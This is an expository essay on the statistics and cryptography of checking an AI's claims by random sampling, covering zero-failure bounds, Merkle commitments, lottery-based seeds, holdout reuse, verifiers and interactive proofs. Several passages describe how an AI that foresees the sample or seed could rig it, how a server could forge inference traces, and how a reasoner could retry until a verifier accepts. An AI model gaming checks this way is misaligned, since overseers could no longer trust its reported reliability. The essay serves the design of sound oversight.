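Suppose someone picks 10,000 of the million designs at random and secretly weakens them. The reviewer then tests 298 different designs, chosen by any scheme. Until one collapses, the reviewer sees only survivals, which don't show which of the untested designs are weak. Any scheme is therefore as likely to miss all the weak designs as random selection, and that chance is 5.001%. A reviewer who always passes a perfect catalogue must also pass the weakened one whenever all the tested designs survive, which happens just more often than the 5% limit allows. So 299 tests is the minimum for this example, unless the reviewer sometimes rejects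 perfect catalogues.

The general argument is short. Among n designs tested, the expected number of weak ones is nε, so the chance of hitting at least one is at most nε. To catch the weakened catalogue with probability 1 − δ, the reviewer needs nε to be at least 1 − δ, and hence

n ≥ (1 − δ)/ε.

With ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this gives 95 checks, which is below the true minimum, but it shows that the number of checks must grow in proportion to 1/ε. To use fewer, the reviewer needs to know something about how the cases are related.

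### The best of 1,000 candidates

The rule above applies to a single concept that the AI chose before the reviewer drew the sample, not to one that the AI used the same sample to choose.

Suppose the AI has 1,000 candidate definitions of "braced", each of which predicts whether every design in the catalogue will survive or collapse. The AI looks at load-test results for 299 random designs and submits a definition that got all of them right. If all 1,000 candidates have an error rate of exactly 1%, each has about a 5% chance of getting all 299 right, so on average about 50 of them will have a perfect record. The AI can submit any of those, and its record will match that of a definition with no errors.

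Learning theory deals with this problem through PAC learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The letters stand for "probably approximately correct". "Approximately correct" means that the chosen rule has an error rate below ε, and "probably" means that this happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Shalev-Shwartz, in *Introduction to Machine Learning*, calls a candidate rule a hypothesis, a predictor or a classifier. The theory's simplest bound covers a finite number m of them, and follows from the zero-failure rule in three steps:

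1. A single candidate with an error rate of ε or more fits all n results with probability at most e^(−εn).
2. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The chance that any bad candidate fits all the results is therefore at most m × e^(−εn).
3. Setting this equal to δ and solving gives

n = ln(m/δ) / ε.

For m = 1,000, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, ln(20,000) is about 9.9, so the reviewer needs 991 checks instead of 300. The bound holds however the AI chooses among the candidates that fit, even though all of them are checked against the same sample.

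The number of checks grows slowly with m, the number of candidates. A million candidates require 1,682 checks, and each thousandfold increase adds about 690. But m is hard to know because it has to include every definition the AI could have submitted if it had seen different results, not only the ones it wrote down. If the AI could have chosen any definition that fits in 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, m is about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and the bound rises to about 70,000 checks. Shorter definitions need fewer checks, which is one mathematical reason to prefer simple concepts.

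It usually takes less work to let the AI search freely, make it commit to one concept, and then draw 299 fresh predictions. The fresh sample then tests only one candidate, as long as the AI doesn't revise the concept afterwards and reuse the same checks.

A reviewer who checks many concepts needs a similar correction. If 20 concepts each have an error rate of 1% and each gets 299 tests, about one will pass on average. To keep the chance of passing even one bad concept below 5%, the reviewer can allow each a risk of 5%/20, which takes 597 tests per concept. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the same need in reliability engineering and safety certification, where people monitor many kinds of failure, most of which they have never seen.

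### What 95% confidence means

If 299 randomly sampled predictions all pass, the reviewer can report with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. The 95% is 1 − δ, so, like δ, it describes how the method performs over repeated samples, not the probability that this particular concept is sound.

To get such a probability, the reviewer needs a prior, a judgment made before the test about how likely each error rate is. Bayes' rule then gives

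odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio compares how probable the results are under each of two hypotheses. If the concept is perfect, 299 survivals are certain. If its error rate is 1%, they have a probability of about 5%. The clean run therefore multiplies the odds of "perfect" against "1%" by about 20. Against an error rate of 0.1%, it multiplies them by only 1.35.

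With more than two possible error rates, reviewers often express a prior as imaginary earlier results. Suppose one reviewer's experience with AI-made concepts is worth 50 earlier tests with one failure, and another's is worth 50 tests with five failures. After the same 299 survivals, the first is 97% sure that the error rate is below 1% and the second is only 27% sure. Both have done the arithmetic correctly. (The calculation treats the imaginary tests as a beta distribution, the usual choice for an unknown proportion.)

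Using a prior meant to be neutral doesn't avoid the disagreement when no errors have been found, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. They consider a new contrast agent for X-rays that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 1.8%. Priors that statisticians commonly call noninformative give limits from 1.8% down to almost zero, depending on which prior is used. These priors also put half their probability on risks above 50%, though nobody believed the contrast agent was that dangerous.

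Winkler and colleagues recommend basing the prior on what people already know. The old agent caused serious reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. With a prior centered on that rate, the upper limit for the new agent came to 0.11%, one sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure. That low limit comes mostly from experience with the old agent, though. A reviewer who can't follow an AI's concept may have no comparable experience, and I would trust a prior least in that case.

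An upper limit is also the wrong number to use in later calculations. The daughter of Smith, one of Winkler's coauthors, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder soon after birth. Hers was the first positive after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the test never gave false positives, she certainly had the disorder. With the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate, the probability that she had it was 1.8%. With a prior based on expert advice, it was 5.3%. Using a cautiously high false-positive rate had made the disorder look less likely than it was.

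Quigley, Revie and Dawson propose 2/(5n) as a single best estimate of the error rate when n checks find no errors (*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*). For 299 footbridges, that would be 0.13%. They apply the formula to a hospital that changed its treatment of sepsis and then had no preventable deaths among 50 patients. The estimate is 0.8%, which they take as a sign of improvement because the national rate is 1%. But the evidence is weak, since a hospital still at 1% would have no such deaths among 50 patients about 60% of the time.

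### Clean sheets in AI safety tests

The same arithmetic applies when AI developers red-team a model, which means trying to provoke it into harmful answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the zero-failure rule to eight public test sets. One of them, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts would give none on a test of that size 73% of the time. The figure is 59% for the 520 prompts of AdvBench and 12% for the 2,100 prompts of the largest set.

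The same tests are much better at catching common failures. A model that gives a harmful answer to one in 100 prompts would get through 520 prompts without one only 0.5% of the time. Kaur therefore rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless, and asks developers to publish the upper limit on the failure rate when they report no failures. For 520 prompts without a harmful answer, that limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174.

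Kaur also compares how strongly zero harmful answers and one harmful answer favor a harm rate of 0.5% over 1%. Among 520 prompts, one would expect about five harmful answers at 1% and two or three at 0.5%. A single harmful answer therefore favors the lower rate by a factor of nearly 7, and zero favors it by a factor of about 14. When the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, zero harmful answers favor the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3. These harm rates are assumed, not measured from particular models, so the results show what tests of this size can distinguish, not how safe any model is.

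The calculations also treat the prompts as independent, which makes the tests look more precise than they are. Authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the rest. With 25 prompts per template and a within-template correlation of ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 150 independent ones.

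Even a published count of failures can be hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's report on its 2023 model Claude 2, four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The Clopper–Pearson interval for that rate runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the report didn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate relevant to users.

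## Keeping the draw unpredictable and the concept fixed

The 299-test rule holds only if the false predictions are already in the list when the reviewer draws the sample. If the AI can still change the list after learning which entries the reviewer will check, finding no failures in the sample is almost no evidence about the other entries.

Suppose 100,000 of the million braced designs are weak. The AI has an accurate simulation of the load test, but it is too slow to run on the whole list. A fair draw of 299 designs would miss every weak one about twice in 100 trillion draws. But if the AI learns the 299 positions beforehand, it can simulate just those designs and swap the 30 or so weak ones with sound designs from elsewhere in the list. All 299 designs then pass the load test, even though the list still contains 100,000 weak ones.

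An AI that knows the random numbers in advance can rig the sample. A computer usually draws a sample by starting from a number called a seed, and the same seed with the same list always gives the same sample. If the AI knows the seed and which designs are weak, it can keep shuffling the list until the sample misses all the weak ones. With an error rate of 3%, about one shuffle in 9,000 gives such a sample, and a computer can try that many within minutes.

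All of this can happen without any intent to deceive. An AI trying to make its list reliable might well put most of its effort into the entries it expects the reviewer to test.

The work therefore has to go in this order:

1. The AI fixes its definition, labels and predictions. The reviewer fixes the weights, the sample size, the rule for passing and the method for turning random numbers into list positions.
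2. They record all of this so that any later change would show.
3. A source that neither of them controls or can foresee supplies the random numbers.
4. The reviewer draws the sample and checks it.

Once the record exists, the AI may see the sample, unless the AI could influence the tests. The reviewer can also test extra designs on a hunch, but those don't count towards the 299.

### Recording the list

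The simplest way to record the list is to give a copy to someone both sides trust. If there is no such person, or if the AI's developer wants to keep most of the list confidential, the developer can publish a cryptographic commitment, a short string that later lets anyone confirm what was in the list.

Such commitments use a hash function, a program that turns any file into a string of fixed length, often 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, but changing even one letter of the file gives a very different string. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two files that give the same string.

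If the reviewer will eventually see the whole list, the hash of the file is enough. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, makes it possible to confirm single entries without seeing the others:

1. Write each prediction on its own line, with its position in the list, the design, the label, the weight and a long random number. Hash every line.
2. Join the hashes in neighboring pairs and hash each pair, which leaves half as many.
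3. Repeat until one hash is left. For a million lines this takes 20 rounds. Publish this last hash, the root.
4. To open entry 618,204, reveal its line and the 20 hashes that it pairs with on the way up. The reviewer redoes those 20 rounds and compares the result with the published root.

If the developer changes a label after publishing the root, the hash of that line changes, and so does every hash above it, including the root. Each line includes its position so that the developer can't answer a request for one entry with another. It also includes a random number, which keeps the labels of unopened entries secret. Without that number, someone who knew a design could hash its line with each possible label and see which hash matched.

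A commitment shows only that the list hasn't changed, so every prediction on it may still be false. The developer could also prepare 20 different lists, publish 20 roots and, after the draw, open whichever list did best. The reviewer should accept only one root per review and keep a public log of all roots.

### Random numbers from a lottery

A reviewer who only needs to convince themselves can roll dice after the AI has committed to its list. Everyone else has to trust the reviewer, who could test one sample, find a collapse and draw another without reporting the first.

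The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, had a similar problem. Each year it randomly picks ten volunteers for the committee that nominates its leaders, and it wants to give nobody grounds to suspect favoritism. *Publicly Verifiable Nominations Committee (NomCom) Random Selection* (Eastlake, 2004) describes a method in which the organizer publishes a numbered list of volunteers, names future public lotteries and gives the exact formula for turning their results into a selection. After the lotteries, anyone can repeat the calculation.

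The formula joins the winning numbers into one string and hashes it together with a counter, which gives a series of very large numbers. For footbridges, the reviewer would divide the first number by 1,000,000 and take the remainder plus one as the first design's position on the list. The reviewer would then remove that design from the list, divide the second number by 999,999, and so on.

Adding or deleting a single entry changes the divisor and can change the whole selection. Eastlake therefore keeps people of doubtful eligibility on the published list and skips any who are drawn and turn out to be ineligible. A reviewer can treat disputed designs the same way.

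Eastlake advises using only three or four sources of randomness, such as lotteries, because each extra one may be late or canceled, and warns against stock prices, which mergers, splits and trading suspensions can make ambiguous. The source whose result comes last should supply a large part of the randomness. Otherwise someone with a little influence over it could work out every remaining outcome and push for a favorable one.

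A seed with too few possible values is dangerous even if nobody can influence it. A three-digit lottery has 1,000 outcomes, so it allows only 1,000 samples of 299 designs, which together cover at most 299,000 of the million positions. The AI could work out all these samples in advance and put its weak designs in the other 701,000 positions. It would then be certain to pass despite an error rate of 70%. Combining three lotteries with a million outcomes each prevents this, because it gives a billion billion possible seeds.

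In IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025), the committee's chair responded to complaints about the timing by moving every lottery to after 7 July, when the period for contesting the list ended. The next year's list became final on 8 July, and IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Volunteer Selection Process* (2026) named four lotteries with draws between 8 and 11 July.

### Opening random entries of a computation

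If the predictions come from a generator and the AI labels each new case on request, there can't be a fixed list of labels. The AI itself has to stay fixed instead, and the reviewer needs some assurance that the labels came from that AI.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial solution. It covers the case where a customer pays for answers from one model and suspects that the server is running a cheaper one. Existing methods can prove that every step of the computation was correct, but one of them takes around 15 minutes per answer for a language model with 13 billion parameters. Anchuri and colleagues check only a few randomly chosen steps, which cuts the time to produce a proof to milliseconds.

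The method starts with a hash tree over the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. Someone trustworthy has to build this tree correctly when training ends. For each answer, the server also commits to the trace, the list of values that all the network's neurons took while computing that answer. Only then does the customer send a random number, which picks a path from one output neuron back to the input, one neuron per layer. The server opens the values and weights along the path, and the customer checks each neuron on it with the formula

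aⱼ = φ(w₁ⱼa₁ + w₂ⱼa₂ + …),

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the values of the neurons that feed into neuron j, the w's are the weights on those connections, and φ is a fixed function. If the server knew the path before committing, it would only have to make the values along that path fit together.

Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking single random neurons. But a false trace differed from a true one mostly in the late layers, so it would probably pass a check in an early layer. Checking a path avoids this problem because a path goes through every layer.

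In experiments with image classifiers and the language model Llama-2-7B, the path check detected a substituted model on every path tested. Three methods of forging a trace to hide a false answer also failed across millions of checked paths.

A forger might be harder to catch if they altered only one neuron in a layer of 4,000, because a random path has a 1 in 4,000 chance of passing through it. Under the zero-failure rule, catching the change with 95% probability would take about 12,000 paths. Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against arbitrary cheating with language models as an open problem. They suggest their method for cases where a cheating server would face many checks over time, or where a heavy penalty would deter cheating even if the risk of detection were small.

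### Revising a concept after it fails

Suppose three of the 299 footbridges collapse. All three were designed for soft ground, so the AI excludes such designs from "braced". If the reviewer tests the new version on the same sample, it will pass whether soft ground caused the collapses or was a coincidence, because the revision excludes all three failures. If it was a coincidence, the error rate is still about 1%. The reviewer therefore needs a fresh sample to test the new version.

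Fresh draws don't remove the advantage of trying many times, however. If a bad concept has a 5% chance of passing each time, the chance of at least one false pass in 20 independent tries is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

With five tries it is 23%. The 64% is a maximum, because versions with error rates above 1% pass less often.

One remedy is to split δ across the attempts, as a reviewer would when checking 20 separate concepts. If the reviewer allows at most 20 attempts, each needs 597 clean tests to pass, so the worst case is 11,940 tests. The total will usually be much lower, because the reviewer can stop an attempt at the first collapse. With an error rate of 1%, the first collapse comes after about 100 tests on average, so 19 failed attempts followed by a pass would take about 2,500 tests.

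If the reviewer doesn't know how many attempts there will be, attempt number k can have a risk of δ/(k(k + 1)), because these risks add up to no more than δ however many attempts there are. The first attempt then takes 368 clean tests, the second 477 and the twentieth 900. Whether or not the total is known in advance, the reviewer must know about every attempt, which is another use for the public log of roots.

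### Reusing a hidden sample

With hour-long tests, the reviewer would rather use the same results again. This is possible if the AI learns very little about them.

Suppose the reviewer draws 597 designs at random from the whole catalogue, tests them, and keeps the results secret. Each version of the AI's definition predicts, for every design in the catalogue, whether it will survive. The reviewer tells the AI only whether a version got all 597 right, and stops after the first one that does. Until then every answer is "failed", so the AI learns only how many versions have failed. Its 20 versions can therefore be treated as if they had been fixed before the draw. Each bad version has at most a 0.25% chance of passing, so the chance that any bad version passes is at most 5%, and 597 tests are enough for all 20 attempts.

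*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves a more general rule. If the answers so far contain k bits of information, there are at most 2ᵏ possible histories, so there are at most 2ᵏ versions the AI might submit next. The risk of a false pass grows by at most that factor. If the reviewer gives 20 pass-or-fail answers and doesn't stop at the first pass, 1,678 tests are enough to keep the total risk below 5%. If the reviewer publishes all the results, k equals the number of tests and the guarantee is worthless.

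A bare "failed" gives the AI little help in improving its concept. The reviewer can therefore give it a separate set of test results to study and keep the hidden sample for confirmation. Dwork and colleagues' main method, Thresholdout, works with two sets of this kind. When someone proposes a rule, it does the following:

1. It calculates the rule's average score on the open set and on the hidden set.
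2. If the two are within a threshold of each other, it returns the score on the open set, which the proposer could have calculated anyway. It adds random noise to the threshold to blur the boundary.
3. If they are further apart, the rule has fitted peculiarities of the open set. Thresholdout then returns the hidden score with noise added and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

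A simulation showed the danger of working without a method like Thresholdout. It used 20,000 cases, half open and half hidden. Each case had 10,000 random measurements and a label set by a coin flip, so no rule could predict the labels with more than 50% accuracy. A simulated analyst kept the measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves and combined 500 of them into a rule. The rule appeared to be more than 63% accurate on both halves, even though the hidden half was meant to catch such mistakes. When Thresholdout controlled access to the hidden half, the analyst got a valid estimate of the rule's accuracy. In a second simulation, 20 measurements were related to the label, and the analyst still found a good rule using Thresholdout.

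Thresholdout needs too many hidden cases for a reviewer with a few hundred tests, because it estimates a score instead of only detecting failures. With the constants in the proof, answering 20 questions to within one percentage point would take about 113 million hidden cases, even with a budget of one, which is far more than the whole catalogue. Dwork and colleagues don't intend those constants for direct use, and 10,000 hidden cases were enough in their simulations.

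However, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by the same authors, reports that for arbitrary questions about averages, no computationally efficient method can do much better than a sample size that grows with the square root of the number of questions. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) offers an alternative that can confirm many more kinds of hypotheses without a separate analysis for each kind.

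### When a reasoner revises against a verifier

Repeated tries cause the same trouble when a program does the checking. Language models often solve a problem by writing out a chain of reasoning, and developers train other models, called verifiers, to find the first wrong step. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) studies how many examples it takes to train a reliable verifier.

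In the simplest setting, the training examples are random solutions, each with its first wrong step marked, and the aim is an error rate below ε on new solutions from the same source. If one of the candidate verifiers is perfect, the number of examples needed follows the same formula as for an AI choosing among many definitions of "braced". With a million candidates, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, 1,682 examples are enough, and any candidate that fits them all can be chosen.

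Such a verifier may work well until someone uses it to improve solutions. If it flags the fourth step, the reasoner replaces that step and tries again until the verifier accepts the solution. If the verifier misses 1% of faulty solutions, the chance that it accepts at least one in 100 independent faulty tries is 63%. The real chance could be much higher, because the 1% applies only to solutions like those in training, and the reasoner's revisions may look quite different.

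Balcan and colleagues therefore define a stronger goal, a "trustable" verifier. Problems still come from a fixed random source. On all but a share ε of them, the verifier must reject every faulty solution, however it was produced, and still accept correct ones. So on most problems, the reasoner can't get a faulty solution accepted by trying again.

The number of training problems needed depends on how many correct solutions each problem has. If there are only a few and the training data include all of them, the same formula applies, and 1,682 problems are enough in the example. Every faulty solution departs from the correct ones at some step, so the verifier can learn from the correct solutions and each wrong step that departs from them. The method requires a finite set of possible steps. It also treats any step outside the listed solutions as wrong, even if it is logically valid.

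If a problem has many correct solutions and the training data include only one random example for each problem, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers rather than to its logarithm. In the worst case, each candidate rejects a different group of solutions, so a correct example rules out only the candidate that rejects its group. With a million candidates, even 250,000 examples would leave at least a one-in-three chance of failure for any verifier that accepts at least half of the correct solutions. Some families of candidates need far fewer examples. If each candidate allows a different subset of n axioms, there are 2ⁿ candidates, but the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to n.

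Much of this difficulty comes from requiring that the verifier never accept a wrong step. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) study a verifier that receives solutions in any order, even one designed to confuse it, and learns the right answer after each verdict. With a million candidates, a verifier that must never accept a wrong step may make up to 999,999 mistakes, all of them rejections of correct steps. Allowing it to accept one wrong step lowers their bound to 1,413 total mistakes, and allowing two lowers it to 181. They still recommend keeping wrong acceptances low in fields like medicine and law, because later reasoning can build on an accepted error, while a mistaken rejection often only requires another try.

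## Judging each prediction when the judge makes mistakes

The 299-test plan assumes the reviewer judges every load test correctly, but reviewers misread gauges and overlook cracks. A false pass is a failed bridge recorded as sound, and a false alarm is a sound bridge recorded as failed.

### What each kind of mistake costs

Suppose the reviewer notices 80% of failures, whatever kind they are. If 1% of the designs fail, a random test then reports a failure 0.8% of the time. With a catch rate of s, the zero-failure formula becomes

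n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − sε)),

which gives 373 tests instead of 299. Even a reviewer who misses half of all failures needs only 598.

False alarms do more damage. If the reviewer wrongly fails 0.5% of sound designs, it will reject a perfect concept 78% of the time over 299 tests, because the chance of passing them all is 0.995²⁹⁹, or about 22%. Adding tests makes rejection more likely, and with 373 tests it happens 85% of the time.

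As before, the repair is to allow a few failures. If a concept has an error rate of p and the reviewer raises false alarms at a rate of f, the share of tests that report a failure is

sp + f(1 − p).

A reviewer who catches every failure but has a false-alarm rate of 0.5% will, on average, report failures in 0.5% of tests for a perfect concept and about 1.5% for one with an error rate of 1%. Telling the two apart takes 1,048 tests, or about half a year's work, and the concept passes if the reviewer reports no more than nine failures.

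| Tests | Reported failures allowed | Perfect concept passes | 1% concept passes, with false alarms | 1% concept passes, without false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 22% | 1% | 5% |
| 1,048 | 9 | 96% | 5% | 40% |
| 3,137 | 22 | 95% | under 0.1% | 5% |

The 1,048-test plan allows nine failures on the assumption that about five will be false alarms. If the reviewer raises no false alarms, a concept with a 1% error rate passes 40% of the time, as the last column shows. A reviewer who isn't sure of the false-alarm rate has to set the failure limit as if that rate were zero, which takes 3,137 tests.

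Getting a second opinion takes much less work. The reviewer can ask another engineer to judge the recording of every reported failure, and count the failure only if both engineers agree. If their mistakes are independent, the false alarm rate drops from 0.5% to 0.0025%. The second engineer may also miss some real failures. If each catches 80%, together they confirm 64%, so the plan needs 467 tests. A perfect concept then passes about 99% of the time. Like the other rules, this one has to be set before the draw.

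### An untrusted AI and a conference schedule

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give a protocol that allows for both kinds of mistake. It borrows from interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover without trusting it. In their main example, an AI proposes a schedule for a conference and claims the schedule has no conflicts.

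1. The organizer turns the claim into a list of J requirements before talking to the AI. Ten sessions give 100 requirements. Ten say that a session's room and speakers are available. The other 90 cover the 45 pairs of sessions, with one requirement per pair for rooms and one for speakers.
2. The organizer draws one requirement at random and asks the AI for the records and times that show it holds.
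3. The organizer compares these with the original records, and rejects the schedule if they don't match or if the requirement fails.
4. Each passed check raises an evidence value. The organizer accepts the schedule once the value reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for δ = 5%.
5. If the organizer runs out of time before that, the schedule is rejected.

If the schedule has a conflict, at least one of the J requirements fails, and a random draw finds it with probability at least 1/J. A correctly performed check therefore passes a bad schedule with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J, whatever the AI answers. The organizer performs each check correctly with probability at least c. In the worst case every botched check passes, so the chance of a pass is at most

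1 − c(1 − q).

With J = 100 and c = 90%, this bound is 0.991. It uses the same correction as for missed failures, with c as the catch rate and 1 − q as the error rate.

The evidence value starts at 1. Each pass multiplies it by 1 divided by the bound, or about 1.009 here. It reaches 2.5 after 100 passes and 19.9 after 331, and first exceeds 20 after 332. A failed check sets it to zero and ends the review.

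The organizer can safely look at the value after every check and stop as soon as it reaches 20. When the schedule is bad, each check multiplies the value by 1/0.991 with probability at most 0.991 and otherwise reduces it to zero, so the value never grows on average. Since it starts at 1, a bad schedule has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, because a higher chance would make the average value at stopping greater than 1. The argument still works if the AI adapts its answers to earlier questions, or if some checks are stronger than others. For example, passing a check that a bad schedule passes at most half the time would double the value.

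An organizer may also want to follow a hunch, for example that a busy speaker is double-booked. Zhang and colleagues allow this if the organizer draws from the full list with a fixed probability λ in each round and follows hunches in the rest. The AI sees the question but not how the organizer chose it. Because a hunch may be useless, only the random draws count toward the bound, which becomes 1 − cλ/J. With λ = 20%, acceptance takes 1,663 passes instead of 332. About 333 of those rounds are random draws, so the hunches add work without replacing any random checking, though they may expose a conflict much sooner.

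### Why extra checks endanger true claims

A good schedule can fail any check, either because the AI cites the wrong record or because the organizer misreads the right one. If the AI answers adequately with probability at least a, and the organizer reads the right record correctly with probability at least c, a good schedule passes all n checks with probability at least (ac)ⁿ. With a perfect AI and c = 90%, this lower bound is less than one in a quadrillion after 332 checks.

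The real chance would be much higher, since many slips do no harm. But Zhang and colleagues' bounds must hold even if every slip passes a bad schedule or fails a good one. To guarantee that a good schedule passes 95% of the time, the organizer would have to slip less than once in about 5,800 checks.

Zhang and colleagues point out that it would be easier in this example to check all 100 requirements once. A longer list doesn't help, because the claim is that there are *no* conflicts, and a single conflict is harder to find in a longer list. The same method would take about three million random tests to check the claim that every one of a million footbridges will survive. The reviewer needs far fewer tests for the claim that fewer than 1% will fail, because q is then 99% however long the list is.

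Stronger checks give the reviewer more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an AI has multiplied two large tables of numbers. Instead of redoing the multiplication, the reviewer can multiply both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of zeros and ones, which exposes a wrong answer at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare five such checks with one full recalculation, assuming that a person makes a mistake in about 6% of full recalculations. The chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most 6.2% with the recalculation and at most 3.3% with the five quick checks, which also accept a right answer at least 91% of the time. If the reviewer wants to accept a wrong answer at most 5% of the time and a right one at least 90% of the time, five checks meet both targets, but four could accept too many wrong answers and six could reject too many right ones. The human error rates are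 invented, and nobody has measured them for this task.

The paper's experiments used only AI reviewers, which chose their own questions and didn't apply the evidence rule, so the experiments don't test the guarantee. They do show that a reviewer can fail to tell correct answers from wrong ones when the questions get harder. On 198 graduate-level science questions, Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 questioned the larger Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. Haiku accepted 67% of the correct first answers without a change and 15% of the wrong ones. On 513 harder questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones.

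### Letting the AI do most of the judging

AI judges are cheap enough to run on thousands of cases, but many are too inaccurate to detect rare errors by themselves. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of verifiers used in training language models, reports that one AI judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. At those rates, the judge would reject about 16.2% of the predictions of a perfect concept, and 16.7% of the predictions of a concept that is wrong 1% of the time. Telling the two concepts apart would take around 59,000 checks, even if the reviewer knew the judge's error rates exactly.

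Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, use the reviewer to check the AI's judgments instead. Measuring a rate to within g normally takes about 1/g² checks. In the simplest version of their method, the AI does that many and the reviewer does only about 1/g:

1. The reviewer draws about 1/g² random cases.
2. The AI gives a verdict on every one of them.
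3. The reviewer compares the average of the verdicts with the rate that the AI claimed.
4. The reviewer then picks about 1/g of the cases at random, tests them, and rejects the claim if any result differs from the AI's verdict.

If the claimed rate is wrong by more than g, either the AI's verdicts don't average out to it or a sizable share of them are wrong. The reviewer can check the average with simple arithmetic. To catch the AI in the second case, the reviewer only needs to find one wrong verdict, which takes much less work than measuring a rate. The AI must give all its verdicts before it learns which ones the reviewer will test.

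Suppose the AI claims that 70% of the designs it did *not* call braced would also survive, and the reviewer wants to verify this to within one percentage point. With load tests alone, that would take about 8,400 tests, or four years of work. Instead, the AI can simulate 50,000 random unbraced designs, which is enough for the sample's survival rate to be within half a point of the true rate. The reviewer then load-tests 736 of them. If every result matches the AI's verdict, probably fewer than 0.5% of the verdicts are wrong, so the AI's figure is within one point of the truth. Allowing a 2.5% risk of error in each step keeps the total risk at 5%.

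Couteau and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. Up to a constant factor, the reviewer needs at least 1/g evaluations, and the reviewer and the AI together need at least 1/g². They also show that, for rates that aren't close to 0% or 100%, an honest AI always faces some risk of rejection unless it and the reviewer together examine a fixed share of the whole list.

The AI's help doesn't reduce the number of tests needed to check the claim that fewer than 1% of braced designs would fail, because the zero-failure rule requires only 300 tests without it. Couteau and colleagues note this exception. The method is useful for rates in the middle of the range, like the 70% above.

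A reviewer who draws cases from a real population still has to collect about 1/g² of them, despite judging only a few. If a program generates the cases from random numbers, the reviewer can generate only the ones to be tested. A public lottery can then fix a single sample for everyone, so the AI's developer evaluates it once and many auditors can each check a small part.

#### When the AI and the reviewer disagree

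An honest AI will sometimes be wrong. If 0.1% of its verdicts differ from the load tests, it has only a 48% chance of matching them in all 736 comparisons. Disagreement will be far more common on matters of judgment, such as whether an answer is harmful.

Couteau and colleagues therefore also give a version that tolerates some mismatches. The AI states the total for the whole sample, then the totals for its two halves before learning which half the reviewer will follow. They keep splitting the chosen half in the same way until one case is left. The reviewer judges that case and notes any mismatch. If the AI's original total is wrong, the error has to go into one half or the other at every split, so the final mismatch is on average at least the error in that total divided by the number of cases. The reviewer repeats this many times and accepts if the mismatch rate is at most g/2.

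Let κ be a limit on the average disagreement between the two judges. An honest claim can then look wrong by up to κ, and a false one can look better by up to κ, so the usable gap shrinks from g to

η = g − 2κ.

The AI needs about 1/η² evaluations and the reviewer about g/η², where η is the usable gap. If g is one percentage point and the average disagreement is at most 0.3 points, the usable gap is 0.4 points, and both need about six times as many evaluations as they would with no disagreement. If the average disagreement can be as high as 0.5 points, the usable gap is zero and the method stops working.

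The protocol assumes κ is known and doesn't check it. It also certifies the rate according to the *AI's* judgments, so an auditor who thinks the AI is too lenient about harm would learn only that the AI had honestly reported the rate by its own standard.

### When to call in the expert

Another way to save effort is to run a quick check on everything and send only the doubtful cases to an expert. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study quick checks that score each answer between 0 and 1. Their method accepts answers above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one, and sends the rest to the expert. For footbridges, the quick check could be a simulation and the expert check could be a load test.

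Some of the confidently accepted cases must also go to the expert, chosen at random. Otherwise a simulation that confidently passes weak designs would never meet a load test, and nobody would find out. Each time the expert finds a false prediction, the method updates the upper threshold:

new threshold = old threshold + h(A − α)/r.

Here A is 1 if the score was above the threshold and 0 if it wasn't, α is the share of false predictions that the user is willing to accept without an expert check, h sets the step size, and r is the chance that this case had of going to the expert. Dividing by r makes a mistake found among cases with a 10% chance of referral count ten times, to make up for similar mistakes that nobody saw. The threshold rises when too many false predictions get past it and falls when very few do. A matching rule moves the lower threshold to limit false alarms.

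In one experiment, a language model solved small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. With an expert check on every step, it solved 44.2% of them and used 5.32 expert checks per puzzle. The two-threshold method solved 43.1% with 2.87 expert checks per puzzle, 46% fewer, while the non-expert check alone solved only 33.6%. The reduction was smaller on hard mathematics problems, where the non-expert check's scores were less decisive. There, the method solved 60% of the problems using 2 expert checks per problem, compared with 63.5% using 2.8 checks.

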